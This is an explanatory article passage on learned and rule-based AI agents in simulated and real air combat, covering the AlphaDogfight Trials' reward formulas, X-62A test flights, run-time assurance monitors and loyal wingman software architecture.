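where d is the distance in feet. At 3,000 feet the rate is zero. At 1,500 feet it is 1500/2500, or 0.6, and at 500 feet it reaches 1. Any closer, it drops back to zero. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it descended below 1,000 feet, a limit known as the hard deck. A fight that went on for five minutes was a draw.

Fighter pilots try to get behind an opponent because it can't shoot back from there, but the formula has no term for angle, so in this simulator a hit from the front did as much damage as a hit from behind. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, closing at 1,250 feet per second, and cross the firing zone in two seconds. An agent that keeps its nose on the target throughout inflicts an average of 0.5 damage per second, or 1 in total, which ends the fight on the first pass if the target starts with a health of 1.

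The last 300 feet, from 800 down to 500, make up 12 percent of the firing zone but yield about 23 percent of the damage. An agent that maximizes its score under this rule has a strong incentive to keep flying at the enemy until the two nearly collide, even if no programmer has told it to attack head-on.

### Inside Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin called its agent PHANG-MAN, for "Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers". It consisted of four neural networks in two layers. Three were low-level policies that could each fly the whole fight, setting the throttle, rudder and other controls 50 times a second. The fourth, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly.

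The engineers trained all four with soft actor-critic, a method that develops two kinds of network together. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action in a given situation, and training corrects these estimates against what happened in the simulator. The actor then shifts toward the actions that the critic rates highly. "Soft" refers to a bonus for variety, which changes the goal of training to

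maximize Σ E[rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. α sets the size of the entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions where rewards are low, but when one action clearly earns the most reward, that reward outweighs the bonus and the policy settles on that action.

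The three low-level policies used the same algorithm, the same observations and networks of the same size. They flew differently mainly because the engineers gave them different rewards and different starting positions:

- The Control Zone policy learned to reach the region behind an opponent's tail from which the opponent cannot shake off a pursuer. Fighter pilots helped to design its reward.
- The Aggressive Shooter learned to take the shots that did the most damage, even if they left it exposed.
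- The Conservative Shooter learned to hold a scoring position, even if each second in it scored little.

The position term in the Control Zone reward is an example of expert knowledge built into a learned system. It gave an aircraft +1 for being directly behind its opponent with its nose on the target, and −1 when the opponent was directly behind it. A head-on meeting also scored −1, so the term discouraged head-on attacks even though the damage rule made them advantageous. For the two shooters, the engineers replaced the term with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing. Both shooters then learned to attack from every side, including the front.

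PHANG-MAN's behavior was learned, but people made many of the decisions that shaped it. They chose three policies, defined a purpose for each and wrote the reward formulas. Former pilots and other experts watched recordings of the fights, and the engineers revised the formulas in response. "The AI taught itself to dogfight" would therefore be a poor description of the work. The behavior was still not rule-based as defined here, because no hand-written condition selected a maneuver.

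Training the low-level policies took up to a month. The engineers then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. PHANG-MAN first faced easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half of the fights that had a winner, the engineers added harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' agents. It also trained against BUD FSM, so hand-written rules helped shape the learned policy but were not part of it.

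The version of the selector that Lockheed Martin entered in the final outperformed individual policies flying alone. In 100 test fights against the Conservative Shooter, it won 62 and lost 26. Against the Aggressive Shooter, it won 65 and lost 16. The selector also used a different mix of policies against a randomly moving opponent than against a copy of itself.

Pope and colleagues also found that identical frozen networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, by about one part in a million. With 50 commands every simulated second, these differences accumulated until the aircraft flew visibly different paths, and some wins became losses. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, and fixed the problem by cutting inputs to six decimal places and commands to two. A frozen model's behavior can therefore depend on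 the hardware as well as the model's parameters.

### Aurora's hybrid approach

Aurora mixed hand-written and learned methods much more openly. It started with proportional navigation, a standard guidance technique that steers a pursuer according to how fast the direction to its target is changing. It also built an expert system that made decisions using state machines and goals designed by pilots.

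Aurora then used these rule-based agents to help train the learned ones. It first trained its neural network through imitation learning, in which a network copies examples of good behavior, and had it practice against the earlier agents. Aurora then moved on to self-play. The last design that Hussain and colleagues describe was a hierarchy like Lockheed Martin's, with a master policy above specialists with names such as "snapper" and "tracker".

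Aurora chose this structure so that people could understand it. When the master hands control to the tracker, an engineer knows what the aircraft is trying to do, although the tracker's own parameters remain unreadable. Hussain and colleagues concluded that performance and interpretability are hard to balance. They describe the team's approach as a combination of machine learning, expert systems and conventional control, but they don't specify how much hand-written code was left in the agent that flew in the final. "Hybrid" is a fair label for the project, but it may not fit the finished agent.

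### Heron's agent and the head-on attack

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the trials with an agent called Falco. Benjamin Bell, who led Falco's development, said at a question-and-answer session after the dogfight that Heron had not tried to combine any expert systems with its reinforcement learning, Tech Monitor reported. One network handled everything from the flight controls to tactics.

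Like Lockheed Martin, Heron started with soft actor-critic, but its agents stopped improving. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Brett Darcey, a vice president at Heron, recalled that the company switched in February or March 2020 to proximal policy optimization, which limits how much each training update can change the policy. Heron's reward was fairly simple and depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target.

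Falco trained in a league, a broader form of self-play. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, the league contained 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Darcey said Heron "didn't hand program" the head-on attack and described how it emerged from the league. As the agents became good at conventional maneuvers, they found it hard to get behind one another, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that opened with a shot from the front won more often, so Heron kept those.

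Eric Squires, who helped lead Georgia Tech Research Institute's entry, saw the tactic as a sign of how capably the agent had learned on its own. He explained in GTRI (2020) that the pilots his team interviewed considered it critical to get behind the opponent and stay there. His own team's agent had also surprised its developers with behavior they hadn't taught it.

Squires is right that Heron did not program the head-on attack, but the simulator's damage rule probably explains much of why its agent learned it. Lockheed Martin's shooters also learned to attack from the front, with a different algorithm and different training opponents. The most likely explanation is something the two teams shared, and both trained in a simulator that counted head-on hits in full. The agents learned the tactic, but they did so in response to a scoring rule that people had written. It is harder to say whether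 an unusual tactic can prove that an unknown system learned it.

At a live question-and-answer session that Aviation Today (2020) covered, Bell said that Falco issued about 10 commands a second, while most competitors seemed to use about 50. The slower rate made Falco's flight smoother and forced the agent to line up its shots early, since it had fewer chances to correct its aim.

### The tournament

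The teams' agents flew against APL's agents at events in November 2019 and January 2020, and against each other at a virtual scrimmage in May. Trevithick (2020) noted in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* that the first event used a simulated F-15 before the contest switched to the F-16. Aviation Week reported that the agents had struggled simply to fly the aircraft in November, but by January some of their maneuvers looked familiar to fighter pilots.

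The final ran from August 18 to 20, 2020. All eight teams faced five APL opponents on the first day and one another on the second. The best four then entered a knockout round, with 20 fights per match from neutral starting positions. DeMay and colleagues give the results in aircraft shot down:

| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| Semifinal | Lockheed Martin 13, PhysicsAI 2 |
| Semifinal | Heron Systems 17, Aurora 2 |
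| Final | Heron Systems 16, Lockheed Martin 4 |

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) lists Heron first, followed by Lockheed Martin, Aurora and PhysicsAI. Aurora also says it finished third, although PhysicsAI was one place ahead of it going into the last day and both lost their semifinals.

The final was decided in the first few seconds of each fight. Bell's explanation in Aviation Week was that Falco aimed more steadily as the two aircraft flew at each other, so it kept doing damage when Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had drifted off target. Figures from Pope and colleagues suggest that distance mattered more. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more hits than Falco over the match, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. If PHANG-MAN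 survived the first exchange, it could usually gain the better position.

Pope and colleagues suspected that their training had caused this caution. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health for part of the training, which made a quick kill impossible and a good position more valuable. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations, so PHANG-MAN could not detect when it was about to win.

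Their published formulas point to a further cause. At distances under 1,950 feet, they multiply the reward for aiming at the opponent by

f(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50))

This factor is 0.98 at 1,200 feet and 0.5 at 1,000 feet, but only 0.02 at 800 feet. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays near full strength down to about 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, where the simulator inflicted the most damage, PHANG-MAN's training gave almost no reward for shooting and a heavy penalty for being shot at. An agent that learned this reward well should turn away at about 800 feet, as PHANG-MAN did. The network appears to have correctly learned a slightly flawed reward, which is the drawback of reward shaping that DeMay and colleagues described.

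### Five fights against a pilot

Heron's prize was a match against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes Banger as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, who had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The pilot flew with a virtual reality headset and replica controls.

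Falco won all five fights, and Banger never hit it. Most fights ended quickly because Falco scored from the front when the aircraft first met. Banger lasted longer each time, and in the fifth fight survived the early passes by maneuvering aggressively and descending toward the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic because, as Bell admitted, Heron's agents had flown through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had concentrated on that fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit.

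Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues, although Heron's match got most of the publicity. Lockheed's result makes Heron's win less likely to be a fluke of one company's software, but both agents benefited from the same simulator and damage rule.

Banger's training was a handicap in the simulator. Air Force rules for practice fights forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire guns at angles of more than 135 degrees, which excludes head-on attacks. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the program at DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator, so the rules did not strictly bind Banger, but they had shaped the pilot's habits. Aviation Week quotes Banger as saying that a pilot may be uncomfortable flying into a position where a collision is possible, and that the AI exploited this.

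### What the simulator left out

The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of the opponent at every moment, with no sensor noise. A real fighter has to estimate these from radar, cameras and the pilot's eyes, and it can lose track of the other aircraft completely. Exact data especially favored Falco's style. Keeping the nose within 1 degree of a target 1,500 feet away means aiming within about 26 feet of it, so even a small error in the estimated position could turn a hit into a miss. Darcey agreed that the agent had a great advantage over the human but argued that the purpose was to show the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

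The fights were also always one against one and guns-only, so the agents never had to deal with missiles, coordinate with a wingman or decide whether an aircraft was hostile. One simplification helped the human, since Banger sat in a chair and did not have to endure the g-forces of a real high-speed turn.

No agent could learn during the contest, so the learned agents were all frozen models, and only the pilot learned anything during the five human-versus-AI fights. The trials therefore offer no evidence about online learning, although news reports of an AI that "learned to dogfight" could easily give the impression that they do. Five fights were also too few to show whether a human could eventually find a weakness in an opponent that never changes.

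Heron's Darcey told Janes that the company had won because its agent learned everything from aircraft control to tactics, while other teams relied on expert systems or hybrids. The trials support this only weakly. The final was between two learned agents, and the loser's reward formulas may explain much of the result. Teams also differed in staff, computing power and experience, and no one tested the methods with these held equal. Darcey himself thought Heron might have lost if the final had taken place in June or July.

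Learning with neural networks was not the only way to beat an expert in a simulator. Pope and colleagues mention an earlier agent that defeated a graduate of the Air Force weapons school using genetic fuzzy trees, which are sets of if-then rules that an evolutionary search tunes. That agent would fall somewhere in the middle of a scale from hand-written to learned.

The trials showed that by August 2020, learned policies could fly a realistic model of a fighter and beat an expert at a simplified gun fight, after less than a year of development. Scripted opponents such as Zombie were useful as targets, and rule-based ones were useful as practice opponents. APL compared BUD FSM to a novice and AlphaMav0 to an expert, but this described only its own agents, so it can't show that the best possible rules would lose to the best possible network.

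### Four billion of what?

Reports of Heron's victory often included the number 4 billion, but they differed on what it referred to. Aviation Week mentioned both "at least 4 billion training examples" and billions of dogfights in the same article. Behr's *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation* reported more than 4 billion simulations. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported 4 billion dogfights and equated them with about 12 years of combat experience.

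When Overt Defense asked about the "four billion steps", Darcey said they were units of time in the simulator, and that he thought each lasted a hundred milliseconds. This fits Bell's statement that Falco issued about 10 commands a second. At each step, the agent observed the situation and chose an action.

The 4 billion figure cannot be a count of dogfights. Four billion steps of 0.1 seconds come to 400 million seconds, or about 12.7 years, which is probably the source of the 12-year figure. If 4 billion dogfights had fitted into that time, each would have lasted a tenth of a second. Four billion steps would make about 1.3 million fights of the maximum five minutes (3,000 steps each), or nearly 7 million one-minute fights (600 steps each). "Training examples" is the best of the published descriptions, "simulations" is misleading, and "dogfights" overstates the count by a factor of several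 hundred or more.

Darcey also said that the agent had 31 years of flight training time, which at 10 steps a second would require nearly 10 billion steps, not 4 billion. The 4 billion may have been a minimum, as "at least" in Aviation Week suggests, or Darcey may have misremembered the length of a step. Even 31 years would be too short for billions of dogfights.

Companies still use simulated years to convey the scale of such work. In May 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the first event of its AI Fight Club, in which AI agents fought four against four in a simulator. The company said its team had run "114 years' worth of tests" in one month. It did not disclose whether the agents were learned, rule-based or a mixture. Readers can't infer this from the figure, because that much simulation could have taught a network a great deal but would have left a state machine's rules unchanged.

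## What changed when learned agents flew real aircraft?

In December 2022, learned agents began flying a real fighter with people on board. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that Lockheed Martin and Calspan had developed for the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School. The agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA program that the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials had prepared for. Because a bad command could now kill someone, engineers put hand-written limits on the agents. They also retrained agents that flew differently in the jet than in the simulator.

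### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied agents for the first flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to start with smaller aircraft but skipped them, which saved at least a year. The agents flew a real jet, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated.

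The Aviationist (2026) reports 12 flights between December 1 and 16. The ACE agents shared these flights with agents from Autonomous Air Combat Operations, an Air Force Research Laboratory program, which fought simulated opponents from beyond visual range. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control.

After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks that September fighting an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably the jets' combined closing speed, since two aircraft flying head-on at 600 miles per hour each would produce it. At that speed,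 they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Defense News, two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents, and they never had to take over the flying.

Officials did not publish who won the fights, citing "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, added that the question missed the nuance of the testing. A single total would indeed combine very different contests, because the crew tried several agents and the X-62A started some fights at a disadvantage. Officials could have avoided this problem by publishing results for each agent and starting position. Without those results, outsiders can't tell how well the agents fought, only that they flew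 these fights safely.

### Retraining between flights

The tactic that won the AlphaDogfight Trials would have been unacceptable in real flight. The simulator's damage rule gave agents the most credit for shooting from 500 feet, but Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists a minimum separation of 1,000 feet for the real flights. It also lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the simulator's.

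Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the trials. It trained its agents with reinforcement learning against a league of opponents, in millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before an agent could fly, engineers tested it in a more detailed simulator and then on real aircraft hardware. The company expected the agent to score kills in more than 90 percent of offensive matches and to die in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. These figures were conditions for flying, not results against the crewed F-16.

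Shield AI found that simulation did not match flight exactly. Pilots complained that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers built this constraint into the agent's training, and later flights were more precise and safer. Because the rule was now part of a learned policy, reviewers could not check it as a line of code, and the agent would follow it only as well as it had learned to in training.

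Shield AI retrained agents on the ground, sometimes between sorties. Defense News reports that teams also uploaded software to the jet, occasionally during a flight. A mid-flight upload could change an agent's behavior without any online learning.

The program's best-known figure is probably a poor measure of learning. Kohler reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Retraining a network changes its parameters, which engineers normally store as tables of numbers and would not count as lines of code, so much of the total was probably hand-written. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the changes before each test, says they included the agents, control laws, test points, network constraints and onboard software.

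The ACE developers have published much less about their flying agents than Lockheed Martin did about its AlphaDogfight entry. A smaller project shows the gap between simulator and aircraft more clearly. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose learned controller had trouble in its first real flights. Its developers couldn't tell whether the controller was flying badly or the sensors were locating the target poorly. When they replaced the target with a virtual one, whose exact position a computer could supply, the controller intercepted it.

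The test also revealed a fault that had not appeared in simulation. Simulated engagements ended when the aircraft reached its target, but in the real test the aircraft kept flying. In three of six runs at a stationary virtual target, the interceptor flew through the target and then maneuvered aggressively to bring it back into view. This is a simple form of distribution shift, because training had never covered the moments after a hit.

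The X-62A dogfights resembled the flights against the virtual target. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School at the time and later managed DARPA's next air combat program, told Aerospace America that the X-62A agents had "perfect" information and used no live sensors. The 2023 flights tested whether a learned policy could control a real jet, but not whether it could cope with a sensor that lost track of the enemy.

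### A learned controller inside hand-written limits

American fighters already had a system that could take control from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts later than a human pilot would, so that it doesn't interrupt deliberate low flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a flight in which an instructor shouted for another pilot to recover from a dive. Auto GCAS took over at the third call.

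For those few seconds Auto GCAS is highly autonomous, since it flies the jet without requiring human approval. It is also entirely rule-based. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) confirms that it contains no machine learning or neural network.

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance, with a human as the controller that the monitor overrides. A neural network can take the human's place without any change to the method. Suppose a learned policy must stay above 10,000 feet, and the jet can reduce its rate of descent by 100 feet per second every second. A simple version would be:

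```
every 0.02 s:
    command = policy(observation)
    height_lost = descent_rate² / (2 × 100)
    margin = altitude - height_lost - 10,000
    if margin > 0:  send command to the aircraft
    else:           roll wings level and pull up
```

The monitor calculates the margin. It estimates how much height the jet would lose if it began to recover now, and treats the descent rate as zero when the jet is climbing. A jet descending at 500 feet per second would lose 1,250 feet, so the boundary is at 11,250 feet. At 250 feet per second, it would lose only about 313 feet, so the boundary would be much lower. Once the jet crosses the boundary, the "else" line switches control to the backup controller, which pulls up. Control returns to the policy when the margin is positive again.

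The monitor never examines the policy's parameters. It would work in the same way with a network, a behavior tree or a tired pilot.

A plain switch can be abrupt, and it may flick back and forth near the boundary. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe two alternatives. A latched system keeps the backup controller in charge until the aircraft meets set conditions. A filter looks for the safe command u that is closest to the one the network wanted:

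minimize ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to every safety constraint

If the network's command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flying a third alternative on the X-62A itself. Their system mixes the two commands gradually:

u = (1 − λ) u_desired + λ u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the jet would have during the backup maneuver, treated as zero if negative, and β sets how sharply the system reacts. If β is 0.005 per foot, λ is less than 0.01 at a margin of 1,000 feet, so the pilot hardly notices the system. At 200 feet the backup supplies 37 percent of the command, and at zero it has full control. The backup maneuver in these tests was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the jet away from the edge of the permitted area.

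The team completed 14 test points during five flights in September 2024. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system prevented both. In another, the pilot pulled hard against a 4 g limit, and the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight delay.

Every command that the system corrected in these flights came from a human. The results are good evidence that the limits can contain a hostile controller, but they don't show how a learned agent would behave near the boundary. The mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. A margin calculated from a poor model could be wrong even if the monitor's code is correct.

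Hobbs and colleagues planned several layers of protection for a hypothetical test, "Have Leash", in which a network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft:

| Layer | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Learned | Steers toward its place in the formation |
| Run-time assurance | Hand-written | Adjusts commands that would cause a collision or leave the test area |
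| Safety trips | Hand-written | Turn off the experiment and restore normal handling |
| Safety pilot | Human | Can take control at any time |

ACE's arrangement was broadly similar. APL built the software that connected every agent to the X-62A and included training rules and safety protocols in it, but APL has not explained whether the software corrected an agent's commands or only reported violations. Officials present it as a success that the pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights. That result is harder to interpret because automatic limits may have intervened, and officials have not published a count of any interventions.

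These layers also affect certification, the formal approval an aircraft needs for routine service. Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Experimental jets can fly with special precautions, but an air force would struggle to use the same software routinely. Hobbs and colleagues note that proving safety by conventional testing might take hundreds of billions of hours. Run-time assurance could shorten the process because regulators could certify the small, hand-written monitor and backup controller even if nobody could certify the network.

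A monitor guards only against dangers that engineers have defined as limits. It can keep a jet above 10,000 feet, but it can't stop a policy from choosing poor tactics or the wrong target unless engineers can specify what counts as poor or wrong.

### What the official wording leaves open

Kohler wrote in the official account that the flights proved "non-deterministic artificial intelligence" could be safe in aerospace. "Non-deterministic" is a poor description of a learned system, since a trained network whose weights no longer change can be deterministic. The word may mean that the ACE agents chose some of their actions at random, or just that people found them hard to predict. The difference affects testing, because engineers can replay a deterministic agent's decision exactly but would have to run a random one many times to learn how often it does something dangerous.

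The same account calls the flights the "first-ever use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems". This is much more informative than "AI-enabled", because it names machine learning and implies that a mistake could endanger the aircraft. The "first-ever" claim needs a narrow reading, because NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks in its flight control software in the 2000s. Those networks helped a human pilot control the jet and did not choose tactics.

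Neither phrase identifies which of the functions used on a particular flight were learned. Shield AI's agents clearly had learned maneuvering, but the company says it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so some parts may have been hand-written. Perception was hardly an issue, since the agents received exact data. Pilots also switched between agents from different developers during the tests, so "the AI" could refer to different software within the same week.

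### The XQ-58A Valkyrie

The Air Force soon flew learned agents in an aircraft with no pilot aboard to take over. On July 25, 2023, a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie jet flew for three hours over the test ranges of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* attributes the flight to "machine-learning trained" algorithms from the program that had shared the X-62A in December 2022.

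There is good evidence that these agents were learned. The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control* (2023) quotes Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, on bringing neural networks trained in simulation into the real world. Gray said the networks needed millions of training runs, which would be unaffordable in a real F-16. The algorithms had flown on the X-62A ten times before they moved to the Valkyrie.

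The laboratory disclosed far less about what the agent did. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and that the agent solved a "tactically relevant" challenge problem. The Air Force did not name the problem, describe the safety layers or say how much of the three hours the agent was in control.

Since Hobbs and Heiner worked at the same laboratory, their combination of a network, run-time assurance and safety trips is a reasonable guess at the general design. But the last layer in their plan was a pilot in the cockpit, and the Valkyrie has no pilot on board. Something else had to handle a failure of the other layers, perhaps a remote operator or an automatic return to base. At least one layer was very likely hand-written, which would make the aircraft a hybrid system, but this is not confirmed.

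### Adding real sensors

Sweden tested a learned agent with live sensor data in 2025. The agent, Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, took control of a Gripen E fighter during three flights over the Baltic Sea on May 28 and June 3. Saab, which makes the Gripen, installed the software in an ordinary version of the jet. In the third flight, Centaur maneuvered against a crewed Gripen D from beyond visual range and signaled the Gripen E's pilot when to fire simulated weapons.

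The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen's sensors supplied targeting data, with help from an airborne radar aircraft. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and they sometimes cut off the command data. Centaur therefore worked with less certain information than the ACE agents did. The companies did not publish a score, so it's hard to judge how well Centaur performed.

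Helsing (2025) was unusually direct about how Centaur works, saying that it uses neural networks and learned through self-play reinforcement learning. The company claimed that Centaur could acquire "decades" of virtual experience in 24 hours. Helsing did not publish its rewards or describe any hand-written limits, although a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* reports that the team planned to continue training after the flights, which suggests that Centaur was updated between flights and did not learn in the air.

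Helsing's figures for training time are consistent only under some readings of "pilot year". ZME Science reported one million flight hours in 72 hours, which is about 38 years of continuous flying per day and matches the company's "decades". But Antoine Bordes, a Helsing vice president, told reporters that the agent had flown about 50 "pilot years" in a few hours. At the first rate, 50 years of continuous flying would take more than 30 hours. The figures can be reconciled if a pilot year means the few hundred hours a pilot spends in the air each year, in which case reading it as a calendar year would overestimate the training many times over.

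The X-62A was still using simulated threats in late 2025. In a project called Have Remy, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles, then flew at least five of them against simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points in the air.

The team prepared the agents for differences between the simulator and the aircraft through domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions during training. If the simulated jet is sometimes slightly slower or quicker to roll, the agent can't rely on one exact value, and the real jet will ideally fall within the range it trained on. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, described one odd result to Aerospace America. To turn left, an agent banked right and pushed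 the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". The maneuver works because pushing the nose down makes the wings push the jet toward its belly, which faces left in a steep right bank.

The X-62A's agents began using live sensor data in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. An infrared pod tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position. The company mentioned training but did not name a method. It also did not say whether the pod's tracking used a learned model, so perception and maneuver could have been different kinds of behavior.

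Bennet (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that a parallel set of tests added an agent from an outside developer and improved the rules that keep agents within limits set by the operator. The next upgrade will add a radar.

DARPA has moved to more ordinary F-16s. Its follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), uses jets fitted with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots. The agents are to start with dogfights and work up to four-against-four battles, with electronic warfare added along the way.

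Valpiani also said that all earlier American work on AI air combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. The infrared flights had already taken place by then, but the Air Force did not reveal them until August 4 (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Valpiani's statement may still hold for full combat, since an intercept ends before anyone shoots.

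AIR is more realistic than ACE, but less is public about its agents. For ACE, DARPA named the four developers whose software flew in 2022, and Shield AI later explained how it had trained its own. For AIR, DARPA has described thousands of hours of training in simulation but declined to identify the contractors that built the agents.

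## What do loyal wingman programs disclose about their software?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and carries out tasks for the pilot, such as scouting ahead or firing an extra missile. The U.S. Air Force has disclosed who writes the software for its wingmen, how that software connects to the aircraft and when it has flown. Outsiders still can't tell which of the software's decisions, if any, come from a trained model.

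### From Skyborg to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The American effort grew out of Skyborg, a project to build autonomy software that could fly many kinds of drone. The Air Force made Skyborg a priority program in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg* describes a test in October 2021 with two MQ-20 Avengers, jet drones from General Atomics. The drones exchanged messages to coordinate their flight, followed navigation commands and stayed inside geofences, which are map boundaries that the software must not let them cross.

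Engineers can write all of this by hand. A geofence requires little more than repeatedly comparing the aircraft's predicted position with the boundary. Skyborg's modular design would have let developers add a learned function, but the laboratory doesn't mention training in its summary.

Skyborg then passed into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which in April 2024 chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A respectively. The Air Force disclosed much less about the competition to write their software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, officials said in July 2024 that five companies were involved but declined to name them for security reasons. In February 2026 the Air Force confirmed that two of them were Collins Aerospace (part of the defense company RTX),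 with its Sidekick software, and Shield AI, with its Hivemind software. Shield AI had also supplied agents for the X-62A dogfights.

### How one aircraft can run several vendors' software

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the Air Force, divides a wingman's software into two layers. Flight autonomy is the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, and mission autonomy is the replaceable software that determines how to carry out the assigned task. Prus's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* reports that Anduril puts takeoff, level flight, waypoint navigation and landing in the flight layer.

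A simplified example shows how an order might pass through the layers:

| Source | Output |
|---|---|
| Human pilot | An order to patrol an area |
| Mission autonomy | A turn to the west at 20,000 feet |
| Flight autonomy | Movements of the control surfaces and a throttle setting |

A-GRA standardizes the connection between the last two rows, so any mission autonomy that issues commands in the standard form can fly any aircraft that accepts them. Developers would otherwise have to customize their software for each aircraft. Shield AI's Ben Bradley said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that adapting it takes weeks with the standard.

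The U.S. Air Force's main motive is commercial. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents A-GRA as protection against "vendor lock", in which a customer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. The split also lets a company update its mission autonomy without changing the software that keeps the aircraft flying.

That protection does not cover failures in the flight layer itself. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, and in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, General Atomics president David Alexander traced the crash to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. An autopilot belongs to the flight layer, so different mission autonomy would probably not have prevented the accident.

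Compliance with A-GRA is not evidence of learning, because a state machine and a neural network can both issue the command "turn west". Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials set the throttle and rudder 50 times a second. On a CCA, however, flight autonomy does much of that work, so learning would probably be most useful in mission autonomy, for choosing where the aircraft goes.

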